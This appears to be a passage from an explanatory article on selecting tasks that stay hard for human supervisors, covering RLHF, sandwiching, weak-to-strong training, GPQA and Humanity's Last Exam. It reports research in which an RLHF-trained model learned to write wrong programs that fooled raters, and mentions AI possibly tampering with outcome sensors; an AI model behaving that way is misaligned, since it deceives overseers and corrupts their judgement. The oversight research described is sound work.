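# Choosing evaluation tasks that remain hard for humans as AI capabilities grow

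## Why do tests of AI supervision need tasks that people find hard?

The supervisor of an AI system is the person or model that labels, judges or corrects its work. AI companies rely on supervisors to train their models and to decide whether a finished model is fit for release. As models improve, more of their work becomes too long or too specialised for a supervisor to judge with confidence. Scalable oversight refers to methods that help supervisors judge work they could not reliably judge alone. In one method, a second model points out possible errors. In another, called debate, two models argue for opposite answers and the supervisor decides between them.

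Researchers test each of these methods by giving supervisors a set of tasks, with and without the method, and comparing how often their verdicts are right. The choice of tasks largely determines whether the comparison is meaningful.

### Training on human ratings

A large language model first learns to predict text from a very large corpus, and then learns from example answers that people have prepared. Many developers add a further stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these preferences as a score r(x, y) for answer y to prompt x. They then adjust the language model to maximise

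E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(P_θ ‖ P_sft)

Here P_θ is the model being trained and P_sft is the model before this stage of training. The KL term measures how far P_θ has drifted from P_sft, and β sets the size of the penalty for drifting. No term in the formula measures whether an answer is actually good. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Superalignment of Superhuman Intelligence with Large Language Models* that the method assumes the ratings are right, and that this assumption fails once a task is so complex that even experts label it unreliably.

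The tasks that AI can attempt get harder every year, while the difficulty of the work that people can reliably evaluate stays about the same. *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (Leike, 2023) explains where RLHF should start to fail, using the example of a model that writes a large code base with a few subtle bugs. A rater who runs the program and sees it work will approve it despite the bugs, and the reward model will learn to score such programs highly. Paid reviewers do miss bugs. In OpenAI's experiments for *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), models caught more of them than human contractors did. The volume of code also makes supervision harder. By October 2025, OpenAI's automated code reviewer was handling more than 100,000 external code changes a day, according to *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025).

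Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured what happens when training continues past the point where raters can reliably judge the output. Raters in a pilot study had checked programs by writing two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded a small code-writing model whenever its program passed the two simplest tests for a problem. Ten engineering and computer science students then had ten minutes per program to decide whether it was correct, and could run it on their own inputs. After the training, the share of programs the students approved rose by 14.3 percentage points, although the share that were correct barely rose. Their rate of wrong verdicts went from 31.3% to 45.7%. The model had learned to write partly wrong programs that still passed the raters' tests, and its code had become harder to read. Because the model was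 small and the reward was a stand-in for real ratings, the size of the effect may not carry over to current systems.

Companies can choose and train raters more carefully, or give them better interfaces. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) says these measures are likely to be insufficient for research that is difficult to supervise, because human judgement is itself limited. This is why researchers are interested in scalable oversight and in testing whether it works.

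### Four meanings of "hard"

A task can be hard for a person to do but easy to check. Almost no one can beat a grandmaster at chess, but when a chess engine does, Leike notes that an observer only has to look at who won, without understanding the strategy. Wei gives everyday examples in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*. A sudoku takes a long time to solve and moments to check. A team of engineers needs years to write the code behind a site like Instagram, but any visitor can see whether the site works. Checking can take less work than solving for AI systems too. In *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025), the model GLM-4.5 made about 75 tool calls to find a candidate answer to a question that required long web searches, and only 18 to verify one.

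Other work is hard for a person to check, whether or not it was hard to produce. In Wei's example, anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but learning whether it benefits the general population would take years. Some properties of code are easier to check than others. A visitor can see that a website works, but ruling out flaws that let an intruder read private messages may take a full security audit. The LessWrong forum post *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* objects to treating everything that is hard to check as one kind of task. The objection is fair because an audit, though expensive, follows a known procedure, whereas a fuzzy task, such as judging whether a research plan is promising, has no agreed procedure and relies on expert judgement.

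"Hard" may also mean hard for current models. CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to tell people from bots, relied on tasks that were easy for people and hard for machines. *aCAPTCHA* (2026) describes how advances in machine learning broke that assumption. There is now a growing class of tasks that models do easily and people cannot finish in the time allowed. A task's difficulty for models is therefore a poor guide to its difficulty for people, and it changes quickly as models improve.

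A task may be hard only for some groups of people. Most adults cannot answer a question about drug interactions that a pharmacist answers routinely. Researchers therefore report a human baseline, which is the measured performance of a specified group of people given specified time, tools and pay. A baseline from pharmacists with reference books is little help in predicting how members of the public would perform without them.

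Tasks used to test supervision should, above all, be hard for the participating supervisors to check. Judging who won a chess game is unsuitable because the result is easy to check, however well the engine plays. A security review can be suitable, but only if someone other than the supervisor knows where the flaws are.

### Two experimental designs

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. MMLU, for example, consists of multiple-choice questions, largely from practice exams for school, university and the professions. The ground truth is the set of answers or outcomes that an experiment treats as correct. It may be an answer key or the verdict of a panel of experts. For code, it is often a thorough set of tests. Wen and colleagues could count their raters' mistakes because each programming problem came with 34 tests on average, far more than a rater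 would write in ten minutes.

Sandwiching is an experiment in which a model's ability lies between that of the non-experts who supervise it and the experts who score the result. Ajeya Cotra proposed the design in 2021, and *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) illustrates it with medical advice. People without medical training try to get a language model to give only sound advice, without consulting clinicians or medical books, and clinicians judge the outcome only at the end. The non-experts are in the position everyone would be in if they supervised a model more capable than any expert, except that here the clinicians can catch their mistakes.

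Weak-to-strong training means training a stronger model on labels from a weaker supervisor to see whether the model outperforms the supervisor. OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023) used a GPT-2-level model to supervise GPT-4. On language tasks, the resulting model typically performed between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The weak model stands in for people, so the tasks have to be hard for it, but a person might find some of them trivial.

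### Tasks that are too easy

If a supervisor already knows the answer, no method of helping them can show a benefit. Suppose a supervisor working without help can correctly tell whether a short program works 98% of the time. Even a perfect oversight method could raise that score by only two points, so the test could barely distinguish it from a worthless one. The test is just as poor at revealing harm, because a persuasive model will rarely talk supervisors out of answers they know.

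Bowman and colleagues ran into this problem when they gave MMLU questions to five paid participants, who could not use web search or other outside sources. One participant scored 84% without the model's help, well above the model's best result of about 66%. The other four averaged 57%. The researchers excluded the strong participant from the results because a sandwiching experiment assumes that supervisors lack something the model can provide. When the other four could talk with the model, their average rose to 75%, compared with an estimated 90% for experts. The researchers also excluded one of five participants from a parallel reading experiment for the same reason.

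The excluded participant could not have gained 18 points, because that person's unaided score was only six points below the expert estimate. With 100 questions in each condition, the standard error of the difference between two scores is nearly five points, so even a perfect method's effect would have been hard to distinguish from chance. Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that excluding strong performers makes it harder to observe cases in which the model's help achieves nothing.

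A task can also be too easy for the model. If the model is nearly always right, a supervisor who approves everything scores about as well as a careful one, so the scores don't show whether supervisors are using good judgement. On MMLU in 2022, participants would have scored at most 66% by copying the model, so they must have used some judgement of their own to reach 75%. Researchers can make an easy task hard again for the supervisor by having a model argue for the wrong answer, as one side does in a debate.

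### Tasks that nobody can score

Suppose a supervisor has to decide whether a million lines of code are safe to run, and neither the supervisor nor any expert understands the code. The supervisor might reach different verdicts with and without help, but nobody could tell which was right.

Researchers could still measure approval, speed and confidence, but these measures can be misleading. In the user studies of *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people looked for errors in the work of an AI agent that operates a computer. Participants found errors faster and reported more confidence when a new display showed them the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change. Without a ground truth to check answers against, the researchers would probably have counted the display as a success.

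An incomplete ground truth causes a milder form of the same problem. Trębacz and colleagues tested how many serious bugs their automated reviewer found with different amounts of compute. It found a large share even with a small amount, but the test set held only bugs that people had already identified. When the reviewer flagged something new, the researchers could not tell from the test whether it was a real bug or a false alarm.

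Researchers may also move an experiment away from the work that matters because that work is hard to score. Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, studied how non-experts, most of them simulated by a model, could steer an AI system that builds websites. Reviewing a large code base takes substantial expertise, so in their main experiment they scored the requirements document that the system wrote before any code. They compared it with requirements reconstructed from real websites, and in the best case their method raised the share that the document met from 0.359 to 0.554. This result is evidence about whether people can convey what they want, but not about whether they would notice a bug in the finished site.

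Leike's solution is for researchers to take a real answer, insert a subtle flaw, and show the supervisor either the original or the altered version. Because the supervisor doesn't know where the flaw is and the researchers do, the task is hard for the supervisor but easy for the researchers to score. Wei describes this kind of preparation more generally, noting that someone with an answer key, or a set of tests with ample coverage, can quickly check answers that would otherwise be laborious to check.

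### What models can do in late 2026

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tracks progress by the 50% time horizon, which *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) defines as the time people take to complete software tasks that an AI solves with 50% probability. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that this horizon doubles every four months, and that METR has added tasks that would take people far longer than its original ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the abilities that matter for AI research as increasingly hard to measure. In November 2026, METR (2026) called Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above the company's Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results. Models have also overtaken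 some of the experts who might have scored them. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute says that models reached the institute's PhD-level baseline on open-ended chemistry and biology questions in 2024, and later exceeded it by up to 60%. Models do less well on work that calls for judgement. They designed evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

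Wei's explanation for this pattern is that AI is easier to train on tasks whose solutions are easier to verify. If that is right, models will first master the tasks with reliable ground truth that is easy to obtain, and the tasks that remain difficult for them will mostly be ones that researchers struggle to score.

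## What makes a task suitable for testing supervision?

Many benchmarks measure how close machines have come to people, so their designers choose tasks that people do well. Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) built *SuperGLUE* as a harder test of English-language understanding after models overtook the human score on its predecessor, GLUE. They wanted tasks that were beyond the best systems of the time but that most college-educated English speakers could solve, and they excluded anything that required specialist knowledge, such as medical notes or scientific papers. They received about 30 proposals and, after a first round of exclusions, tried the rest on people and on BERT, a leading language model of the period. They dropped tasks that were too hard for people without extensive training and tasks that BERT already did well.

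Some of the tasks rejected from SuperGLUE come close to what supervision researchers need. PAWS-Wiki, for example, involves deciding whether two similar sentences have the same meaning. BERT got 91.9% right and crowd workers 84%. This was a reason to exclude the task from SuperGLUE, but a sandwiching experiment requires a model that is better than the people supervising it. However, Wang and colleagues describe their human baselines as conservative, and note that they depended on clear instructions and on the workers' effort. People may score badly on an easy task because they misunderstood it or rushed.

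SuperGLUE also required each task to have an automatic score that agrees with human judgements of quality. Some writing tasks didn't meet this requirement because the usual automatic scores for generated text are unreliable. Supervision researchers want trustworthy scores too, but open-ended writing and advice are among the tasks that interest them most.

### Tasks without an automatic training signal

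A task can be unsuitable for research on supervision even if a model is far better at it than people. Cotra, in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, which plays Go better than any human and probably makes moves that top players could not reliably recognise as good. But the result of a game is easy to check, and wins and losses are enough of a signal to train the system to its full strength. Cotra prefers fuzzy tasks, for which no such simple signal is adequate.

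Health advice is Cotra's main example. GPT-3, OpenAI's largest language model at the time, had been trained on a great deal of text about symptoms and remedies, and could perhaps have given better advice than strangers on Reddit or Facebook. But it was trained to continue text plausibly, so it tended to answer as a random internet user might. The research problem was to get the best advice the model could give, using feedback from people with less medical knowledge than the model, and to check whether the resulting advice was in fact its best.

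Cotra treats suitability as a matter of degree and offers rules of thumb. If a model can reach superhuman performance without any human feedback or demonstrations, the task is probably not fuzzy enough. Driving mostly fails this test, because distance from other cars, position in the lane and smoothness of acceleration may be adequate training signals. A task is also a poor choice if an existing dataset demonstrates what people want. Researchers should draw out abilities that a model already has, so a project that improves results by making the model larger does not count. The result should also be useful, because a task of no value or interest is unlikely to pose a hard enough problem.

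The closest existing work in 2021 was by Stiennon and colleagues, who had used human ratings to train a model to summarise Reddit posts. Its summaries were better than those the posters had written, but the raters could still judge them. To go further, Cotra proposed sandwiching projects in which people who cannot code train a coding model, or people who know only one of two languages train a translation model, perhaps using a dictionary.

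### Room for better supervision to help

A follow-up to Cotra's post, also from 2021, turns the idea into four conditions for a sandwiching project. It puts less weight on fuzziness because fuzzy tasks are hard to score reliably.

Researchers need a metric they can trust, based on experts or another source of ground truth. They also need a model that can do better than the people who label its training data. The labellers may lack expertise, or the researchers may limit the labellers' time or the amount of text they see. Researchers can confirm that the model has the necessary ability by training a copy directly on the trusted metric, although this can be expensive.

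The third condition is headroom, the distance between the score that simple methods reach and the best score attainable. The follow-up adds that this distance should exist mainly because training rewards the wrong thing. If a model gives poor medical advice because it knows little medicine, better supervision will not help much. In the weaker version of the condition, larger models may score higher, provided that a better training method could also achieve much more with a model of the same ability. In the stronger version, larger models trained in the ordinary way do not improve at all, or remain far below the best possible score however large they become. The author prefers the stronger version because it more closely matches the problem that future systems are expected to pose.

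The last condition is that the task has a natural plan of attack, meaning a method that researchers have reason to think will work and that is no more complicated than the problem requires. The author would accept a method that works for only one kind of task, or that will eventually stop working as models improve, because researchers could still learn from it.

The follow-up applies these conditions to an example. A model answers questions about documents that nearly fill its context, the amount of text it can take in at once. Each labeller sees only snippets of about 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words. The questions can be fairly simple but should require information from several parts of the document.

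The author gives this task 5 out of 5 for its metric, because people who read the whole document can decide whether an answer is right, but only 3 for the model's advantage over its labellers. The model is superhuman only compared with people whose view of the document the researchers have restricted, and suitable questions may be hard to find. Supervision is too easy if one passage contains the answer, but the model may fail if the answer depends on many.

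The task scores only 2 for headroom because two simple approaches might be difficult to beat. Researchers could ask a model the questions with no extra training, or train it on documents short enough for the labellers to read in full and then use it on long ones. Using a larger model would also be one of the best ways to improve performance on the task, so the task meets only the weaker version of the condition.

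The plan of attack scores 4. Researchers could train one model to judge whether a quotation supports an answer, a second to search the document for the most convincing quotation, and a third to choose the answer with the best support. This might fail when a passage's relevance becomes clear only after several steps of reasoning, or when a quotation is misleading out of context.

As AI improves, a task's rating for the model tends to rise while its rating for headroom falls. A model that reads long documents well has a clearer advantage over people who see only fragments, but it may also answer nearly every question correctly without better supervision. A task that was too hard for models in 2021 can therefore become too easy without ever having been a good test.

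### Tasks that reward more work

*A set of tasks for evaluating scalable problem solving*, from the research organisation Ought, addresses the related question of which tasks would show whether factored cognition could scale to much larger problems. In factored cognition, many people each work briefly on a small part of a problem that none of them could solve alone in the time available.

Each of its five proposed tasks emphasises a different ability:

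- Questions about a book, such as why one character did not kiss another, involve more text than one worker can handle.
- Fact checking requires workers to reason in explicit steps where people would usually form an overall impression.
- Exercises from the start of a mathematics textbook use concepts that no worker has time to learn.
- Choosing between holiday rentals means asking the customer questions and responding to the answers.
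- Deciding what someone should work on next requires thought about how to approach the problem.

Ought also wants tasks to be no more complex than necessary, but rich enough that the quality of the answers changes as the budget for human work grows. Researchers can then plot quality against budget, whereas most experiments give a single comparison. If answers stop improving once 50 people have contributed, the method has a limit that researchers would miss in an experiment with 20 people. Ought cautions that success may not generalise to very large budgets, because new problems, such as security failures involving the human workers, might appear only at that scale.

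A task can be suitable for testing supervision without having an answer key. A mathematics exercise has one, and someone who has read a book can score answers about its plot. But the best order for a person's to-do list depends on their circumstances and preferences, so it would be much harder to show that a larger budget had produced a better answer.

### Why the requirements conflict

Leike reduces the problem to three properties. The task should come from the real world, people should be unable to evaluate it directly, and researchers should have some ground truth for scoring the result. Real tasks rarely come with known answers, so somebody has to write them, and anyone who can do so can usually evaluate the task directly as well. The task is therefore too easy for supervisors who have the same skills, but if nobody has those skills, researchers have no ground truth.

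A task can have all three properties only if the scorer knows something the supervisor does not. The scorer may have more expertise, time or information, or may have planted a flaw in the answer. Leike considers sandwiching a good way to create this difference, but less general than planting flaws, because it works only for tasks on which researchers can trust some group of experts.

| Criteria | Who should find the task hard | Source of the score | Other conditions |
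|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | The best models of the time, but not most college-educated English speakers | An automatic metric that agrees with human judgement | No specialist knowledge; public training data |
| Cotra | A chosen group of people whom the model could outperform | More skilled people, in sandwiching projects | No adequate automatic training signal; a useful result |
| 2021 follow-up to Cotra | Labellers with too little expertise, time or information | Experts or another trusted source | Headroom due to poor training signals; a natural plan of attack |
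| Ought | Any one person working for a short time | Not specified | No needless complexity; quality that changes with the budget |
| Leike | People judging without assistance | Some form of ground truth | A task from the real world |

When researchers cannot meet every requirement, realism is often the easiest to give up, but doing so can change why the task is hard. Labellers who see only 200 tokens lack information, so a tool that finds the right passage may be all they need. The same tool might do little for someone who can read an entire physics paper but does not understand it. The 2021 follow-up acknowledges that artificial restrictions usually weaken the comparison with future systems, though its author still expects to learn from them.

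If researchers choose real tasks that supervisors can already judge, they learn only about the conditions in which ordinary human feedback works. Leike expects RLHF to help a great deal with such tasks, and thinks the real difficulty begins with tasks that supervisors can't judge.

Relaxing the need for a score is riskier, because researchers may no longer be able to tell whether a method works. Dividing a fuzzy task into smaller ones may not solve this, since experts may disagree about the parts too, as *Automated alignment is harder than you think* points out. Cotra suggests that researchers could sometimes wait for the outcome, for example by comparing a stock-picking model trained on analysts' feedback with one trained on what prices did over the following year. This takes time, and Cotra doubts that outcomes will remain reliable evidence once AI systems can tamper with the cameras and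 sensors that record them.

Researchers may also be able to manage with partial knowledge. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) presents a way to estimate a system's performance on tasks beyond any single expert, using complementary labels. A complementary label identifies a wrong answer without revealing the right one. Suppose each question has K options and an expert rules out one of the wrong ones at random. A model with accuracy A will choose the excluded option with probability

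(1 − A) / (K − 1)

With four options, a model that chooses the excluded one 10% of the time has an estimated accuracy of 1 − 3 × 0.10, or 70%. This estimate is noisier than one from a full answer key, so researchers in this example would need nearly four times as many questions for the same precision. The calculation also fails if experts mostly exclude options the model would never choose. In practice, the method's estimators therefore combine many complementary labels with a few ordinary ones.

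### Scoring by approval

When researchers have no ground truth, they may instead ask people whether the work looks good. A commenter on Cotra's post thought the research was most likely to fail this way, and considered any project that measured success entirely by human feedback useless at best. Training would produce work designed to impress people, so the least informative projects could also give the most impressive demonstrations. Wen and colleagues' experiment with student raters later supported this concern.

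The commenter made an exception for sandwiching, provided that the experts play no part in training and supply no data for it. Cotra agreed, and regretted not having emphasised this more. The condition is easy to break by accident because, in Cotra's examples, experts first train their own model. This model serves only as a standard that the non-experts must match by a separate process, and Cotra adds that researchers should keep the experts' knowledge out of any tools they build to help the non-experts. Otherwise, the method may depend on people who know more than the model, and there will be none once it is better than every expert. Expert knowledge can also leak in through the final score if researchers check it repeatedly and keep whichever version of their method does best.

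The commenter still gave an 80% chance that nobody would solve the sandwiching problem in a general way without major conceptual progress, arguing that people have faced similar problems for centuries. When a business owner who knows no law works with a lawyer who does not know exactly what the owner wants, they usually produce a worse contract than an owner with legal training would. Another commenter thought the danger was smaller in mathematics, physics and chemistry, where an answer that looks right to people usually is right. For instance, it would be hard to invent a convincing but false recipe for a room-temperature superconductor.

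Experts do not always provide a ground truth. A third commenter imagined crowd workers who on average oppose abortion and experts who on average support access to it. The two groups could disagree without either being factually wrong, so a method that led the workers to the experts' view would not necessarily have improved their judgement. This is less of a problem for medical advice, where people largely agree about what makes an answer good. Sandwiching is therefore easier to interpret when the two groups share a standard and differ mainly in what they know.

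### Measuring the gain from a method

Even a dataset with a reliable answer key can give a misleading picture of progress. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) examined whether benchmarks associated with AI safety measure anything different from general ability. It included two datasets that researchers often use for scalable oversight. GPQA contains graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written so that a web search helps little. QuALITY tests whether a reader has understood a long passage.

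The researchers collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of general ability, and put them in a table B with one row per model and one column per benchmark. They rescaled each column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Principal component analysis then gave them PC₁, the weighted combination of benchmarks along which the models differed most. The general capability score of model i is

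(B · PC₁)ᵢ

This single score accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the chat models' results. Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by this score and compared that ranking with the ranking from each safety dataset. A correlation of 100% would mean the rankings were identical.

The correlation was 77.7% for GPQA and 88.8% for QuALITY. Ordinary capability benchmarks averaged 67.5%, so neither oversight dataset appeared to measure something other than capability. Ranking models by training compute, which the researchers could estimate for 21 of them, gave similar correlations of 77.2% for GPQA and 91.6% for QuALITY. The QuALITY result fits the 2021 follow-up's low headroom rating for its own long-document task, where using a larger model was also likely to be one of the best ways to raise the score.

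Ren and colleagues conclude that a company could present a more capable model as progress on oversight, and that many oversight methods are really ways of improving performance on question answering and mathematics. Their analysis shows that a model's own score on GPQA or QuALITY is poor evidence that anyone can supervise it. The datasets could still be useful for testing supervision, since the correlations only compare models answering without a supervisor. A high correlation may even be expected, because the model has to know things that its supervisors do not.

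Suppose that supervisors simply copy a model's answers. If researchers replace a model that is right 66% of the time with one that is right 90% of the time, the supervisors' score rises by 24 points, although they are supervising no better than before. Researchers can avoid this mistake by keeping the model M, the questions and the kind of supervisor the same, and reporting the gain in accuracy:

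gain = accuracy(supervisor with method, M) − accuracy(supervisor without method, M)

Ren and colleagues doubt that a rule to hold the model constant is enough, because researchers have dropped such rules before. Early metrics for how well image classifiers handle corrupted pictures controlled for general ability, but later studies used metrics that did not. Ren and colleagues would rather build the control into the benchmark. Their example is the Brier score, a common measure of probabilistic predictions, which combines the error in a model's stated confidence with a term that shrinks as the model becomes more accurate. Across chat models answering MMLU questions, the Brier score had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy, while the confidence error alone had a correlation of 20.1%. Reporting the gain provides a similar control for supervision, as long as it is the main result and not a detail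 that later studies can leave out.

The gain from an oversight method also depends on what the supervisor does without it. *Confirmation bias* (2025) explains that some studies have compared oversight methods with direct consultation, in which the supervisor talks to a single untrusted model randomly assigned to defend the right or the wrong answer. Supervisors may trust the model too readily, or look mainly for evidence that supports what they already believe. If they score 60% alone, 55% after consultation and 65% after watching a debate, the gain from debate is ten points over consultation but only five over working alone.

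## How do researchers show that a task is hard for people?

A claim that a task is hard for people depends on an accurate measure of how well supervisors do without help. Any error in that score also carries over into the measured gain from an oversight method. If people did badly only because they rushed, a method that makes them slow down will appear to improve their judgement.

### Choices that change a human baseline

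McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a standard for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities in AI models. A company that compares its model with people should state how many took part, their qualifications and how it recruited them. Qualifications matter because "expert" can describe a new doctoral student or someone with decades in a laboratory. The number of people matters because small groups give uncertain averages. In the standard's invented example of good reporting, 15 specialists average 62%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 52% to 72%, so nobody could say with confidence that a model scoring 70% had beaten them.

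Under the standard, researchers should also report how long participants had, how long they spent, which tools they could use and what reward they received for doing well. Researchers sometimes give people a shortened test to save money, and they should report that too. McCaslin and colleagues worry that a poorly motivated group will make a model look more dangerous than it is. In an experiment on supervision, poor motivation makes the task look harder and the oversight method look more useful than they are.

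Researchers must turn several people's answers into one score. Suppose five people each get 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions right, and their mistakes are unrelated. Their average score is 80%, but the majority answer is right 94% of the time. The average is the better guide if each supervisor will work alone, and the majority vote is better if a panel will decide. The best individual's score shows whether anyone in the group can already do the task. Bowman and colleagues excluded one such participant from their MMLU experiment.

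Tedeschi, Declerck and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, found that popular language benchmarks handled these choices inconsistently. By then, the best systems had passed the human score on six of SuperGLUE's ten tasks. Four of the ten show how much the baselines varied:

| Task | Method of combining people's answers | Hourly pay | Human score | Best system |
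|---|---|---|---|---|
| WiC (word meanings) | Average of individual scores | Not specified | 80.0 | 77.7 |
| RTE (whether one sentence follows from another) | Majority of five | $17 | 93.6 | 96.0 |
| MultiRC (reading) | Majority of four | Not specified | 81.8 | 89.6 |
| ReCoRD (reading) | Not specified | $3.60 | 91.7 | 96.4 |

People and systems mostly answered different sets of questions. The human scores came from 500 of the 3,000 test questions on RTE and from only 100 questions on each of six other tasks. Tedeschi and colleagues suggest that low pay may partly explain the gap on ReCoRD. However, some choices favored people, such as limiting the main test on those six tasks to workers who had scored at or above the median in training.

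Errors in the answer key can also lower human scores. One SuperGLUE question is whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel. According to the accompanying passage, shower gel is a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, but the answer in the key is "true". A person who reads the passage correctly is marked wrong, while a system may give the expected answer because of patterns it learned from the training data.

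Tedeschi and colleagues contrast these baselines with the chess match between IBM's Deep Blue and Garry Kasparov, then world champion. Beating the average crowd worker is a much weaker achievement than beating a champion. For a test of supervision, the baseline should come from people like those who will supervise, working under similar conditions, even if they aren't champions.

### GPQA: testing experts and outsiders

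The GPQA dataset has two human baselines, one to show that experts can answer its questions and another to show that capable outsiders cannot. Rein, Hou and colleagues (2023), who describe its construction in *GPQA*, hired 61 contractors who held or were studying for PhDs in biology, physics or chemistry. Each question went through four steps:

1. An expert wrote a multiple-choice question with four options and explained the answer. The aim was a question that others in the field could answer but outsiders could not, even with a search engine.
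2. A second expert in the field answered it, then read the explanation and suggested improvements.
3. The writer revised the question, and a third expert answered the new version.
4. Three non-experts tried the final version. They were specialists in other fields, so a physicist might face a question about organic chemistry. They could use the whole web but no AI assistants.

Pay averaged about $95 an hour, including bonuses. Question writers earned more when experts answered correctly and non-experts did not, and the people answering earned more for correct answers. The non-experts had to spend at least 15 minutes on each question and spent 37 on average. Haste or lack of interest is therefore unlikely to explain their low scores.

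Experts answered 65% of the questions correctly and non-experts 34%, compared with 25% for guessing. The expert score looks low for questions that experts should be able to answer. Some experts recognised a clear mistake of their own after reading the question writer's explanation, and when Rein and colleagues discounted these mistakes, the expert score rose to 74%. The remaining disagreements may include other expert mistakes and questions whose official answer is wrong or disputable.

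Rein and colleagues collected 546 questions and selected 448 for the main dataset and 198 for a stricter subset called Diamond. A question could enter Diamond only if both experts agreed with its answer and no more than one of the three non-experts answered it correctly. An expert who first answered wrongly could still count as agreeing after acknowledging the mistake.

On Diamond, the experts scored about 81% and the non-experts about 22%, which is worse than guessing. The researchers had chosen questions that these particular non-experts got wrong, so a new group of equal ability would probably score higher. The scores for the whole collection, 65% for experts and 34% for non-experts, do not have this bias and give a better idea of the gap in ability.

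Rein and colleagues built GPQA to make realistic experiments on scalable oversight possible. Its non-experts resemble supervisors who cannot find an answer alone, even with half an hour and a search engine, and researchers can use the answer key to check whether a model's help leads them to the right answer. In 2023, however, the best GPT-4 system tested scored 39%, only five points above the non-experts, so it had little knowledge to offer them. Later models had much more, and eventually began to saturate the benchmark.

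The baseline was also measured using the web as it was in 2023. Search engines now often show an AI-written answer above their results, so researchers who repeated the last step would find it harder to keep AI help out.

### Humanity's Last Exam: starting from what models get wrong

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested its questions on AI models first. Nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly academics and other researchers, wrote questions with short, checkable answers and competed for $500,000 in prizes. Before submitting a question, they had to try it on several leading models. An exact-answer question passed only if every model got it wrong, while a multiple-choice question could pass if one model got it right, to allow for a lucky guess. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that passed.

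Reviewers with graduate degrees then scored these questions and suggested changes. The organisers and the most thorough reviewers picked the best in a second round. The public exam contains 2,500 questions, on subjects from Biblical Hebrew pronunciation to the tail bones of hummingbirds. Texas A&M's *Don't Panic* reports that one computer scientist at the university wrote 73 of them.

Expert review at this stage was much lighter than GPQA's. Reviewers could read the author's solution, and a review took three to five minutes on average. They didn't have to check an answer if doing so would take more than five minutes. Neither round required anyone to answer a question without seeing the solution. The exam therefore had experts' opinions that its questions were hard, but no measured human scores.

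Keeping only the questions that models get wrong also raises the share of questions whose official answer is wrong. Suppose contributors write 100 questions, five of which have a wrong official answer, and the models can solve 76 of the 95 sound ones. The filter removes those 76 but keeps all five faulty questions, because a model that answers them correctly appears to have failed. Five of the remaining 24 questions, or 21%, now have a wrong official answer. GPQA's filter has a similar weakness, since non-experts also appear to fail when the official answer is wrong, but two experts had to answer each question as a check.

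### Answers that few people can check

Before the exam's release, experts audited two samples of 200 questions, and the question writers could respond. After the second audit, Phan and colleagues estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the public answers. After the release, the team paid members of the public to report errors, recruited students from leading US universities to solve a sample in full, and removed questions whose answers were easy to find with a web search.

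Estimates for the natural sciences were higher. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers were probably wrong. Phan and colleagues did their own review of biology, chemistry and health questions and found disagreement on about 18%. That figure rose to 25% when they counted every question to which at least one reviewer objected. Much of the difference between the estimates may therefore come from how each group treated an objection from a single reviewer.

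When reviewers disagree, either a lone objector or the majority can be wrong. In several cases, one reviewer settled the disagreement by citing a decades-old paper or a basic concept that the others had missed. Some questions draw on the contributor's own experiments, so reviewers may find no published work to check them against. Phan and colleagues included such questions to test knowledge that is not readily available online.

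Making a question harder for people also reduces the number who can confirm its answer. Thousands of people can find an error in the answer key for a school mathematics problem. But when only a handful of specialists understand a question, the only support for its answer may be the author's word, and if two specialists disagree, there may be nobody else who can settle the dispute.

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) sorted all 2,500 exam questions into three groups. Outside experts examined each question, several models attempted it eight times, and internal experts made the final decision. They accepted 668 questions unchanged. Another 1,143 had flaws that two expert teams could repair independently without changing what the question was meant to test. The other 689, more than a quarter of the exam, remained uncertain because specialists disagreed, the question relied on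 unusual assumptions, or nobody on the project had the necessary expertise.

The repairs fixed missing conditions and mistakes in explanations as well as wrong answers. Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 points higher on the corrected exam, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions where the original wording or answer had been wrong. Experts made the decisions, but models' answers served as evidence during the checks, so part of the gain could come from the method.

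Wrong keys also hide the benefit of an oversight method. Suppose a supervisor approves or rejects each answer, a share e of the official verdicts is wrong, and these errors have nothing to do with the supervisor's own. Then

measured gain = (1 − 2e) × true gain

If e is 15%, a method that improves supervisors' accuracy by ten points will appear to improve it by seven. The bias is worse when the key's errors match the supervisors' misconceptions, because a method that corrects a misconception then lowers their scores. Phan and colleagues now plan to correct the exam continuously in a version called HLE-Rolling. Researchers who use the exam in supervision experiments should record which version they used.

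### When only the models fail

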